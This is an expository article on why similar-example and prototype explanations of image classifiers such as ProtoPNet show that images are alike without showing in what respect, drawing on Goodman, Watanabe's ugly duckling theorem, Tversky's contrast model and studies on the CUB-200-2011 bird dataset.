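# Limits of similar-example explanations: showing that images are alike without showing why

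## What a similar-example explanation shows

A similar-example explanation of a model's output shows one or more training images, or parts of them, that the model treats as similar to the input. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network trained on thousands of labelled photographs to assign a new photograph to a class, such as a species of bird or a make of car. The explanation has the form "this is an X because it looks like that, which is also an X". People argue this way too, as when radiologists compare a suspected tumour with typical images of tumours. But two images can be alike in many ways, and the explanation usually doesn't show which similarities affected the model's output.

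*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) begins with a classifier that labels a photograph a white pelican. As its reason, the classifier shows a small patch from a training photograph of another white pelican beside the matching patch of the new photograph. It is no surprise that the two patches count as similar, but the reader cannot tell whether this is because of the white neck, the orange colour of the beak or the shape of the beak. A classifier that relied on the white neck might mistake a swan for a pelican, and one that relied on the orange might miss a pelican in poor light. Nauta and colleagues measured the reasons by altering the photograph, but the classifier's own explanation contains only the two patches and a number.

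### Embeddings and similarity scores

That number comes from comparing lists of numbers. A network processes an image in layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The list that a late layer produces is the network's representation of the image, called an embedding. An embedding of 128 numbers is a point in a 128-dimensional space, and the space of all possible embeddings is called the latent space. Training tends to place photographs of the same class near one another in this space, because the final layer can then separate the classes easily.

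Comparing the pixels directly would be simpler, but Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) point out in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of methods that explain by example, that distances between raw inputs describe only the data and reveal nothing about the model. Recent methods therefore measure distance in latent space or weight the input features by their importance to the model.

The most familiar measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in two embeddings *a* and *b*. Many methods skip the root and use the squared distance, *d* = Σ(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)². Cosine similarity compares directions instead: cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products *aᵢbᵢ* and ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. It ranges from −1 to 1 and ignores length, so the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) have the maximum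 similarity of 1 even though the squared distance between them is 5. If all embeddings have length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(*a*, *b*), so the two measures rank neighbours identically.

Either way, the result is a single similarity score, and the addition that produces it hides how much each position contributed. A squared distance of 1 could mean that two embeddings differ by 1 in one position, or by 0.1 in each of a hundred positions. The positions also have no labels such as "orange" or "long beak", so even a reader who had both embeddings could not tell which feature the images share.

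### Nearest examples, retrieved after the fact

One family of methods applies such scores to a network already trained for another purpose. The method computes embeddings for the input and every training image, then returns the nearest example, which is the training image whose embedding is closest to the input's. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, credit the idea to Caruana and colleagues, who suggested it for a network with a single layer. They extended the search to every layer of a deep network. In their experiments, they collected 75 neighbours per layer and used the neighbours' labels to estimate how well the training data supported the output.

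The quality of the retrieved example depends on the similarity measure. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared fourteen such measures. One modest test requires the nearest example to belong to the class the model predicted, since "this is a cat because it resembles that dog" explains nothing. With embeddings from the last hidden layer, the nearest example passed in about 88 percent of cases by Euclidean distance and 89 percent by cosine similarity, compared with 62 and 67 percent for raw pixels. A harder test merged the original classes at random into two large ones and checked whether the nearest example came from the same original class as the input, so that a cat classified as an animal would be explained by another cat and not by a frog. With last-layer embeddings, the nearest example passed this test only about 63 percent of the time.

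*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) describes a refinement that accounts for how the final layer uses the embedding. The method multiplies each number in the embedding by the weight that connects it to the predicted class, then searches for neighbours among these products. A large number that does not affect the predicted class therefore does not affect the search. When a network misreads a handwritten 6 as a 1, for example, the method retrieves the nearest training image of a 1, which lets the reader see how the mistake could have happened.

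### Prototypes built into the model: ProtoPNet

The other family makes the comparison part of the classification itself. The model stores a set of reference vectors, called prototypes, and compares every input with them. The user sees these prototypes as training images or patches. A part-prototype model compares pieces of the image, such as a beak or a wing, and adds up the matches. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, from which most part-prototype models descend. ProtoPNet classifies a photograph of a bird as follows.

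1. **Feature grid.** An ordinary convolutional network turns the photograph, 224 by 224 pixels, into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each of the 49 cells holds an embedding of 128, 256 or 512 numbers and corresponds roughly to one patch of the photograph.
2. **Distances.** ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each class, hence 2,000 for 200 species of bird. Each prototype is a vector of the same length as the embedding in a cell. The model computes the squared Euclidean distance *d* between every prototype and every cell, which makes 98,000 distances for a single photograph.
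3. **Best match.** It converts each distance into a similarity score, log((*d* + 1) / (*d* + ε)), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For each prototype it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. That score measures how strongly the prototype's part is present somewhere in the photograph, wherever that may be.
4. **Weighted sum.** For each class, it multiplies the 2,000 remaining scores by learned weights and adds them up. The class with the highest total wins.

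Because of the logarithm, the score rises steeply as matches get closer. With ε = 0.0001, squared distances of 0.1, 1 and 10 give scores of about 2.40, 0.69 and 0.10, and a perfect match gives 9.21. Chen and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow. Its best match with a prototype of that species' head scores 3.954, while its best match with a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scores 1.447. At the same ε, these scores correspond to squared distances of roughly 0.02 and 0.31.

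The weights start at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. A later stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that a class's score comes almost entirely from resemblance to its own prototypes. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a red-bellied woodpecker's head scores 6.499 against a prototypical head and its wing scores 4.392 against a prototypical wing. At weights of about 1, the two matches add nearly 11 points to the class's score.

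The prototypes begin as free vectors, which training adjusts together with the network. One term in the training objective draws some patch of each training image towards a prototype of the image's own class, and another pushes the image's patches away from the prototypes of all other classes. A free vector has no picture, so ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the nearest embedding of an actual patch from a training image of the same class, a step called projection. The prototype is then numerically identical to that patch's embedding, and the model can display the patch as the prototype's picture. To find the patch's borders, the method enlarges the 7-by-7 map of scores to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle around the top 5 percent of values. The same enlarged map, laid over the input, serves as a heat map of where the match lies, though its reliability is disputed.

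Chen and colleagues present this as an advantage over explanations constructed after the fact, because the comparisons the user sees are the ones that produced the class totals. Many variants have followed. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on part-prototype models, 42 of them about images. Some variants share prototypes between classes, some arrange them in decision trees, and others change the distance measure. ProtoPool kept Euclidean distance, while TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet switched to cosine similarity, according to a table in *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026).

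### The birds of CUB-200-2011

Most experiments on these models use one collection of photographs, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011). As described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues gathered 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr and had crowd workers check and annotate them. The standard split uses 5,994 photographs for training and 5,794 for testing. Bird species are hard to tell apart because they all have the same basic parts, and some pairs, especially among the sparrows, look almost the same even to expert birdwatchers. A single species can also look very different when it is flying, swimming or perched behind a branch.

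Each photograph in CUB-200-2011 comes with a box around the bird, the positions of 15 body parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes, most of which describe the colour, pattern or shape of a particular part. Belly colour, for example, has 15 options. The pelican explanation lacks this kind of description, but ProtoPNet trains only on the species labels. The part positions help researchers check whether a prototype keeps matching the same part of the body, which is one reason the dataset remains in use. *OPAL* (2026), a prototype method, reports results on five collections with fine distinctions between classes. Of these, only CUB-200-2011 has annotated parts.

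Accuracy figures call for caution because a network may already have been trained on some of the test photographs. Caltech warns that some of its photographs also occur in ImageNet, the large collection on which researchers commonly train a network before adapting it to birds. ProtoPNet uses networks trained this way. On photographs cropped to the bird, its accuracy was between 76.1 and 80.2 percent, depending on the underlying network, and at most 3.5 points below that of the same network without prototypes. On uncropped photographs, single ProtoPNets reached 72.7 to 75.7 percent.

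*This Looks Better than That* (Willard, Mokel and colleagues, 2024) has since surpassed those numbers. It replaced Euclidean distance with cosine similarity in the original design and tuned the training settings systematically. These changes were enough to set a new record for part-prototype models on this dataset, and one model classifies 86.2 percent of uncropped photographs correctly with only 253 prototypes. Cosine similarity was more accurate than Euclidean distance with all six underlying networks tested, but it still doesn't show whether colour or shape made the images similar.

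### Four questions about one pair of images

A reader who looks at the two pelican patches may want to know any of four things:

- which training example is similar to the input;
- where in the images the similarity lies;
- what the similarity consists in;
- whether it caused the decision.

Both families of methods identify exactly which example is similar. A nearest example is the training image calculated to be closest under the chosen measure, and a projected prototype has the same embedding as the displayed patch.

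A nearest example is a whole image, so it doesn't show whether the similarity lies in the bird, the water behind it or the framing. A part-prototype model narrows the possibilities by marking a region in each image. A box around the head excludes the feet, but the similarity could still lie in the head's colour, outline or texture.

Neither family shows what makes the images similar. Elhadri and colleagues observe that matching patches to prototypes does not specify whether shape, colour or texture counted, and that the meaning of the score remains unclear. Poché and colleagues find the same gap in nearest examples. If two objects are both red and round, a person may think the colour was the reason when the model relied on the shape. The problem has persisted beyond the early models. In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić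 and colleagues (2026) still start by observing that it is often unclear why two images receive a high or low similarity score.

Whether the similarity caused the decision depends on the family of methods. A network would have given the same output if nobody had searched for a nearest example, so the example is at most evidence of how the network represents the input. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a minimal check in 2018 for methods that highlight the important parts of an input, and Hanawa and colleagues applied it to similar examples. They ranked the training images by similarity to an input twice, once with a trained network and once with a network whose weights were random. If the two rankings nearly coincide, the explanation hardly depends on what the network has learned. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity passed this check when computed on the last hidden layer but failed it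 when computed on all hidden layers together.

In ProtoPNet, by contrast, each match is a term in the sum that decides the class, so the explanation is faithful in the sense that it reports something the model computed. But the user normally sees only the few strongest matches. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented example to show why these may not account for the result. A model with five prototypes sorts penguins into emperor and royal. In one photograph, the strongest match is with the royal beak, with a score of 8, and royal wins by 115 points to 47. A second photograph also scores 8 on the royal beak, but it scores 6 and 7 on two emperor prototypes, and emperor wins by 137 to 115. The royal beak is the strongest match in both photographs, so an explanation that showed only that match would be the same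 for both, even though the model classifies them differently.

Soria and colleagues then counted how many of the strongest matches one must know to be sure of the predicted class, whatever the remaining scores are. For a ProtoPNet trained on CUB-200-2011, the average was 239, and for photographs that the model got wrong it was 352. Showing the ten strongest matches is therefore far from enough. The patch of the other pelican did add to the pelican total, but the reader can't tell whether the model would have classified the photograph as a pelican without it, because that depends on scores that aren't shown.

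## Why "similar" is incomplete without saying in what way

The problem with the two pelican patches is older than neural networks. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued over whether "*a* is similar to *b*" tells anyone anything until the speaker adds in what respect, meaning the feature, such as colour or shape, that the two things share. Sceptics who said it doesn't were partly wrong about conversations between people, because people make comparisons in much the same way, but there is no guarantee that a network and its user do.

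### Goodman's objection

The best-known criticism of similarity is *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman observes that anything is in some way like anything else, so if sharing one property makes two things similar, every pair is similar and the word is useless. If they have to share all their properties, no pair is similar. Under any standard between these two, the answer depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may group the bags by shape, size or colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about who owns them and where they are going. In another example, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water with a drop of red dye. The first two look alike, but someone who wants a drink should group the first with the third, because both are safe to drink.

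A claim that something moves is also incomplete until it gives a frame of reference. But once a claim of similarity says in what respect things are similar, the word "similar" becomes redundant, because "these two birds are similar in having orange beaks" means only that both have orange beaks. Goodman therefore considers "is similar to" little more than "a blank to be filled".

The objection also applies to predicting from past cases, as a classifier does. Suppose a few measurements lie on a straight line. A new point on that line would be similar to the earlier ones, but so would any point off the line, because some curve passes through it and all the earlier points. Predicting the next measurement requires already knowing which kind of similarity matters.

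Every pair in a group can be similar without the whole group sharing a property. Goodman describes three discs: one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two discs share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. In the same way, a photograph can resemble two training images for different reasons.

### The ugly duckling theorem

Counting the properties two things share doesn't measure how similar they are unless we limit which properties count. Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that without such a limit, every pair gets the same count. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because by this count an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

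Four photographs are enough to show how it works: a white pelican, a brown pelican, a swan and a red fire engine. Let every way of selecting some of the four count as a property. Each photograph is either in the selection or out of it, so there are 2⁴ = 16 properties, including the empty one that applies to none of them. The two pelicans share exactly those selections that include both. The swan and the fire engine can each be in or out, which leaves 2² = 4 shared properties:

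- the two pelicans alone, which we call being a pelican;
- the two pelicans and the swan, which we call being a bird;
- the two pelicans and the fire engine, for which we have no word;
- all four.

The white pelican and the fire engine also share four properties: the selection of just those two, the same two with the brown pelican, the same two with the swan, and all four. Every other pair shares four as well. Counting differences doesn't distinguish the pairs either, because each member of a pair has four properties that the other lacks. With *n* objects, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties. Goodman gives the same formula, though he leaves out the empty property and so would count 15 properties here.

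Excluding "being one of the two pelicans or the fire engine" because it isn't a real property means giving it a weight of zero. The theorem leaves no other way to make some pairs more similar than others, as long as similarity depends on shared and unshared properties. If "pelican" and "bird" each have a weight of 1 and everything else has none, the white pelican scores 2 with the brown pelican, 1 with the swan and 0 with the fire engine. If "white", which only the white pelican and the swan share, then gets a weight of 3, the swan overtakes the brown pelican by 4 to 2, even though the photographs haven't changed.

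Philosophers disagree about whether anything justifies weighting some properties more than others. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, considers several ways to escape the theorem's absurd conclusion and settles on weighting properties by how natural or important they are. Goodman had already rejected importance as too volatile because it varies with every change of context and interest. Quine (1969) raised a more basic problem, which is that defining similarity by shared properties leaves us with the unpromising task of settling what counts as a property.

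### Tversky's contrast model

Psychologists needed a theory of the similarity judgements that people actually make. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, proposed one in which the weights are explicit. It describes object *a* by a set of features *A* and object *b* by a set *B*, and calculates their similarity as

*S*(*a*, *b*) = θ *f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α *f*(*A* − *B*) − β *f*(*B* − *A*).

Here *A* ∩ *B* is the set of features both objects have, *A* − *B* those only *a* has, and *B* − *A* those only *b* has. The function *f* measures how salient a set of features is, and the nonnegative weights θ, α and β determine how much shared and unshared features matter. Tversky called this the contrast model.

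Block letters make a simple example if their features are straight strokes, *f* counts the strokes and all three weights are 1. E has four strokes, F has three of those, and I has only the upright. E and F share three strokes and differ in one, so their similarity is 3 − 1 = 2. For F and I it is 1 − 2 = −1, and for E and I it is 1 − 3 = −2.

The direction of the comparison matters when the weights are unequal. If α stays at 1 and β drops to 0.5, the similarity of F to E is 2.5, while the similarity of E to F is only 2. Tversky's participants showed the same kind of asymmetry when they judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. Neither Euclidean distance nor cosine similarity can reproduce this, because swapping two embeddings doesn't change either measure.

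In another of Tversky's examples, adapted from William James, the way in which countries are similar changes from one comparison to the next. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

The contrast model does not explain where the features come from. Tversky acknowledges that people first extract a short list of relevant features from everything they know about an object, and that the formula applies only to this list. Anyone who had both objects' lists and the weights would know in what respects the objects are similar. They could learn very little from the total alone, since a similarity of 2 could come from three shared features and one unshared, or from ten shared and eight unshared.

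### How a comparison supplies its own respects

In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) accept that similarity is very flexible but deny that this makes it empty. They argue that comparing two objects helps determine which features people notice, and that people don't start with a fixed list of features for each one.

In one experiment, 24 students looked at pairs of drawings and typed in what the two had in common and how they differed. Some drawings were ambiguous, such as a comb-like object that had either three or four prongs, depending on whether the last bump counted as one. Half of the students saw this drawing next to one that clearly had three prongs, and the other half next to one that clearly had four. On average, 15.75 descriptions of an ambiguous drawing agreed with the drawing beside it, and only 4.86 agreed with the unseen alternative. Students interpreted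 the ambiguous drawing to match the one beside it even when they were listing differences.

Another experiment asked 63 students to rate the similarity of words from 1 to 9. Black and white scored 2.2 when they appeared as a pair. When students compared black with both white and red on the same screen, the score for black and white rose to 4.0, presumably because red drew attention to what black and white have in common. Students rated sunrise as more similar to sunbeam than to sunset when the pairs appeared separately (5.2 against 4.6), but the order reversed when all three words appeared together (5.7 against 6.4).

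Medin and colleagues also draw on an earlier study by Tversky, in which people chose the country most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 percent chose Sweden and 36 percent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14 percent and Hungary rose to 60 percent. Poland made people think of political systems, which at the time grouped Austria with Sweden, whereas Norway made them think of geography.

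These shifts are large, but they are systematic enough for people to understand one another. Medin and colleagues compare similarity to "two yoked chameleons", each of which limits what the other can do. A listener can therefore often make sense of "*x* is similar to *y*" without being told in what respect. Leaving the respect out can even be useful, because an open-ended claim of similarity invites the listener to look for more shared properties, while little else follows from two things being alike in a single named property.

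This answers Goodman well for conversation, but it applies poorly to the methods described in the previous section, which compute each photograph's embedding separately and then apply a fixed formula to the two results. The input's embedding is the same whichever training image it is compared with, whereas for the students, the number of prongs depended on the neighbouring drawing. A person who looks at an input and its nearest example will compare them in the human way and probably settle on some respect in which they are alike, perhaps with confidence. But nothing in the procedure ensures that this respect is what made the score high.

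### Similarity in many respects at once

It may also be a mistake to expect similarity to rest on a single respect. In *Similarity and Categorization*, Hampton grants that similarity in one stated respect is only identity in that respect. For example, saying that triangles are alike in having three sides just means that they all have three sides. But few everyday concepts have definitions like the triangle's. People find it hard to define "fish" or "sport", though they can easily give typical examples. Hampton argues that such categories form around a prototype, and that an item belongs if it is similar enough to the prototype across many weighted dimensions.

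Things can be similar or different in ways that aren't visible. Two mushrooms may look almost the same although one is deadly, so a cook should give great weight to any small detail that predicts which one it is. A whale looks like a fish but is grouped with the mammals because it has lungs and warm blood.

Hampton tested how far people rely on overall similarity by asking participants about an animal whose parents were both zebras but which looked and behaved like a brown horse after a special diet. Only a third agreed that it was really a zebra. For most of them, appearance and behaviour outweighed parentage, which ought to have settled the question.

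People can judge an object equally similar to two categories but more likely to belong to one of them. Lance Rips asked people to imagine an object halfway in size between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza they had ever seen. They found it about equally similar to both but more likely to be a pizza, since pizzas vary in size and coins don't. Hampton replies that such cases are unusual. He reanalysed earlier data on 17 ordinary categories. For sports, how typical an activity seemed predicted almost perfectly how many people counted it as a sport. Fish had many exceptions to this pattern, but he found few systematic exceptions across the 17 categories.

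If Hampton is right, a classifier that works by overall similarity is quite ordinary, and the answer to "similar in what way?" may be a mixture of colour, outline and texture. The reader still needs to know how much each feature counts. Two people can agree on every fact about the horse-like zebra and disagree about what it is, because one gives more weight to its parents and the other to its looks. Telling them that the animal is "similar to a zebra" would not help them see where they differ.

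### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to image classifiers, the argument runs as follows.

1. A similar-example explanation offers the input's similarity to a training image as the reason for the model's output.
2. The two images are alike in many respects.
3. Neither the images nor the similarity score identifies the respects that made the score high.
4. So the reader does not learn from the explanation in what way the images are similar for the model, and to that extent does not learn the reason for the output.

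The first premise fits ProtoPNet better than it fits a nearest example retrieved after the model has produced its output. With a retrieved example, the reader has to ask what caused the output as well as in what way the images are similar.

The two pelican patches share a white neck, an orange beak and the shape of that beak, which is enough to establish the second premise without Watanabe's theorem or odd properties that combine pelicans with fire engines.

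A box around a patch narrows down the ways the images could be alike, but several usually remain within the box, and the similarity score doesn't distinguish between them.

An explanation that only calls two images similar is incomplete by itself, because it leaves out how they are alike. A well-informed reader may sometimes work out the rest. For example, a user who knows that a model was trained on greyscale images can rule out hue.

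### Does the model's own measure settle the matter?

A defender of similar examples could object that Goodman's complaint concerns loose talk, whereas a trained network has an exact measure of similarity. The weight given to each feature doesn't change from one onlooker to the next, as it does in the luggage example. Training has selected the features and fixed their importance, as the ugly duckling theorem requires. "Similar" therefore has a precise meaning here, which is "close in this latent space".

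Although all of this is true of the model, the reader sees only two pictures and perhaps a number, and the same number can arise in different ways. Imagine a latent space with three axes, for colour, texture and shape. The input has the embedding (2, 2, 1), and two training images have the embeddings (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2). All three embeddings have length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so the cosine similarity between the input and each training image is the sum of the three products in the table, divided by 3 × 3 = 9.

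| Training image | Colour | Texture | Shape | Sum | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 2) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8/9 |
| (1, 2, 2) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8/9 |

Both training images score 8/9, or about 0.89, but colour contributes half of the first image's score and texture contributes half of the second's. The images are also equally far from the input by Euclidean distance, each at a squared distance of 2. The model could show either one as the nearest example, with the same score.

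The difference matters when the input changes. If poor light removes the colour, the input becomes (0, 2, 1). Its similarity to the first training image drops to about 0.60, while its similarity to the second stays at about 0.89. A reader could have predicted this only by knowing how each score was made up, because both scores were originally 8/9.

The axes of a real embedding have no such names, and dividing a real model's score among named concepts takes special methods. The right axes can't be found from the score, because rotating the three axes of the example together would change the numbers in the embeddings but leave both similarities at 8/9.

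A better measure of similarity may make the explanation harder to follow. Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, argues that default measures such as Euclidean distance are rarely meaningful without adjustment. A good measure has to weight features differently and allow for interactions, as when one feature matters only if another has a certain value. But the more complex the measure becomes, the harder it is for a user to see why two cases count as similar, and a user who can't see that is unlikely to accept one case as an explanation of the other. Hüllermeier does not test this argument on users.

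Hüllermeier adds that the degree of similarity is also hard to interpret. Suppose a model rates a mathematics journal B and justifies the rating by pointing to a similar journal that also has a B. The journal's editor may well ask whether the difference between the two is really so small, or large enough for the editor's journal to deserve an A. Hüllermeier instead proposes an analogy between two pairs of journals. In the first pair, one journal has an A, and the other has nearly the same figures but publishes 100 fewer articles a year and has a B. The editor's journal differs in the same way from a third journal, which has an A. This shows the editor that 100 articles a year can make the difference between an A and a B.

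## When the images share several features

A match in a part-prototype model can be ambiguous because one patch can have many features, one prototype can stand for several unrelated things, or several prototypes can stand for the same thing. The most obvious remedy is to show more examples of each prototype. This can narrow down which feature of a patch matters and reveal that a prototype mixes unrelated things, but it doesn't address duplicate prototypes.

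### One patch with many features

*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes how ProtoPNet classified a photograph of a male ruby-throated hummingbird by matching its throat with a training patch that also showed a red throat. Because the red throat distinguishes males from females, a reader who knows birds will probably assume that the model relied on it. Ma and colleagues then trained a model that displays several patches for each prototype. Its patches for the same bird included both red and grey throats, and seemed to share a broader feature, the grey head and the transition to the body. The two models learned their prototypes separately, so ProtoPNet may still have relied on the red, but the comparison shows that a single patch would have looked just as convincing if it hadn't.

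Large patches make the problem worse. Elhadri and colleagues cite a ProtoPNet that distinguished neighbourhoods with low house prices from those with high ones. Its rectangular patches covered so many things that nobody could tell which mattered, and a reader could easily pick out whatever they already expected to matter.

### One prototype for unrelated things

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with clip-art pictures of two children. The children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. A person would want one prototype for the sun and another for the dog. But ProtoPNet's training pulls some patch of every picture in a class towards one of that class's prototypes. The network can do this by giving suns and dogs nearly the same embedding, so that a single prototype covers both. If the model displays that prototype as a sun, a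 reader who sees it matched with another sun will think they understand the prototype, without learning that it also covers dogs.

Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, call a prototype inconsistent if the patches that match it most strongly include two separate groups, each showing a distinct visual feature. Each group must have a minimum number of patches, which they set at two. One of their examples is a prototype that matches both the heads and the wings of birds.

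### Several prototypes for the same region

A model's prototypes can also repeat the same feature, making one reason look like several. In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright (2026) show a ProtoPNet that used six of a class's ten prototypes on nearly identical wing patterns. For the American goldfinch, five of the ten prototypes matched the background. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues also name repetitive prototypes as a common weakness of these models.

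Suppose six wing prototypes each score 4 and have a weight of 1. Together they add 24 points to the class's total, and the explanation lists six matches. If a branch hides the wing, all six scores drop at once. A reader who treated the matches as independent evidence would greatly overestimate how secure the classification is.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, trace the duplication to neural collapse, the tendency observed late in classifier training for all embeddings of a class to become alike. The usual training objective rewards this because it makes the classes easier to separate. In the limit, every embedding of a class equals the class average, so prototypes that training draws towards those embeddings converge on the same point. Many models penalize similar prototypes, but Jia and colleagues argue that the classification objective can outweigh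 this penalty.

They instead require the prototypes of each class to have length 1 and be at right angles to one another. Two of these prototypes can't be identical, because the product *a* · *b* is 1 for identical vectors of length 1 and 0 for vectors at right angles. When they removed this requirement, accuracy on CUB-200-2011 fell from 88.4 to 85.2 percent, and a score for how consistently each prototype matches the same body part fell from 76.8 to 65.0.

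Prototypes at right angles in latent space can still match the same part of a photograph. If all the prototypes of a class have equal weight, rotating them together leaves the squared length of an embedding's projection onto them unchanged, so that quantity can't determine what each prototype represents. Jia and colleagues therefore added two more terms to the training objective, one that concentrates each prototype's matches in a small area and one that penalises overlap between these areas. *OPAL* limits overlap directly by requiring the activations of all prototypes to add up to 1 at every location in the feature grid, so no location can strongly activate two prototypes at once.

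Lin and Wright measure the result with a diversity score, equal to 1 − (redundancy + imbalance) / 2. Redundancy is the overlap between prototypes that match the same body part, and imbalance is how unevenly the prototypes are spread over the parts. ProtoPNet scored 0.152, and Lin and Wright's own model scored 0.427. Their model gives each of a class's ten prototypes a separate view of the features and discourages matches on the background. PixPNet, another part-prototype model, scored slightly higher, at 0.450. But its prototypes corresponded less well to annotated body parts than those of any other model (0.250, against 0.443 for ProtoPNet), so spreading prototypes out doesn't ensure that they match anything recognisable.

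### ProtoConcepts: several patches with the same score

ProtoConcepts, the method that Ma and colleagues propose, displays each prototype as a group of patches and leaves the reader to find what they have in common. Other methods can also list the ten patches closest to a prototype, but those patches usually have different scores. In ProtoConcepts, a prototype is a ball in latent space with a centre and a radius *r*, and every patch inside it gets the same score. If *d* is the squared distance between a patch and the centre, the score is

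min( log((*d* + 1) / (*d* + ε)), log((*r* + 1) / (*r* + ε)) ).

The first term is ProtoPNet's score, and the second is a cap that takes effect once *d* falls to *r*. With *r* = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the cap is about 0.69. A patch at a squared distance of 0.1 would score 2.40 in ProtoPNet but scores 0.69 here, the same as a patch at a squared distance of 1. A patch at a squared distance of 10 lies outside the ball and scores 0.10, as it would in ProtoPNet. For models that use cosine similarity, Ma and colleagues cap the cosine in the same way.

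Training has to make the balls large enough to contain several patches but small enough for those patches to resemble one another. Ma and colleagues add two losses, which are quantities that training tries to make small:

- **Top-*k* cluster loss.** For each training image, this adds up the distances to the *k* nearest prototypes of the correct class, each measured from the image's best-matching patch, and averages the sums over all images. ProtoPNet's version counts only the single nearest prototype.
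- **Radius loss.** This is the sum of the squared radii, Σ *rⱼ*², which keeps the balls compact.

Ma and colleagues found that the choice of *k* greatly affected accuracy in a version of ProtoPool, a model that shares 202 prototypes among all the bird species. With *k* = 1, only about 50 of the balls contained any training patch. The method discards empty balls because it has nothing to display for them, and discarding them reduced accuracy from 85.2 to 67.7 percent. With *k* = 10, about 188 balls contained patches, and accuracy stayed at about 85 percent.

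Showing several patches has little effect on accuracy. Ma and colleagues made nine comparisons on cropped photographs from CUB-200-2011, using three kinds of part-prototype model and five underlying networks. The version with balls ranged from 0.9 percentage points less accurate than the original to 1.2 points more accurate.

The study also tested whether people understood the explanations better. For ten test images, participants saw the strongest matches for the model's two most probable classes and had to say which class the model had chosen. They were right 62.1 percent of the time with ProtoConcepts explanations and 51.5 percent with ProtoPNet explanations, which is not significantly better than guessing. The difference between the groups was significant (*p* = 0.003). However, participants didn't have to name the shared feature, so they could succeed by noticing that one set of patches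 looked more like the test image overall.

Patches in a ball can differ in colour and still score equally even when colour matters, because the ball limits the total distance and not the distance in each feature. For example, a latent space might have axes for colour, texture and shape, and a ball with its centre at (2, 2, 1) and *r* = 1. The patch (1, 2, 1) differs from the centre only in colour, and the patch (2, 1, 1) only in texture. Both have a squared distance of 1 and get the full score of 0.69. A reader who compares them might rule out both colour and texture and conclude that the prototype stands for a shape. But the patch (1, 1, 1), which has the same shape as the centre but differs in both colour and texture, has a squared distance of 2 and scores only 0.41.

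### How much more examples help

Even if a prototype stands for one feature, the reader can isolate it only if the other features vary. Suppose a pelican prototype responds to the shape of the beak. The input and the first training patch also share four irrelevant features: a white neck, an orange beak, smooth feathers and water in the background. The reader looks at further examples and rules out any feature that one of them lacks. If each irrelevant feature has a probability *p* of appearing in a new example, independently of the others, then an average of 4*pⁿ* remain after *n* new examples. The chance that none remain is (1 − *pⁿ*)⁴.

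| *p* | Left after 1 example | Left after 5 | Left after 10 | Chance that none are left after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 72% |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.00002 | 99% |

As an illustration, *p* might be about 0.9 if all the examples show the same species and about 0.3 if they come from varied images. Five varied examples almost always isolate the shape of the beak, while five similar ones usually leave two or three other candidates. At *p* = 0.9, it would take 57 examples to bring the average down to 0.01. CUB-200-2011 has only about 30 training photographs per species, so a prototype that belongs to a single species would not have enough examples. Some features always occur together. If every pelican in the collection has both a long beak and a pouch under it, no number of pelican photographs will show which one the model uses.

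Choosing the examples closest to the input or to the prototype makes this problem worse, because the closest patches tend to be alike in many ways. ProtoConcepts gives all patches in a ball the same score, so a display could avoid this problem by picking the most varied ones without using weaker matches.

A model that shares prototypes between classes can also add variety by including patches from other species. But Ma and colleagues found that sharing tended to make the concepts less clear. One group of patches mostly showed yellow heads and black bodies but also included a bird with red and white stripes. They suggest that an analyst might reasonably decide not to trust such a prototype. That is useful, but the analyst still doesn't know what the prototype responds to. Eliminating features only works if the patches share a relevant feature, and a prototype for suns and dogs has none that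 a person would recognise.

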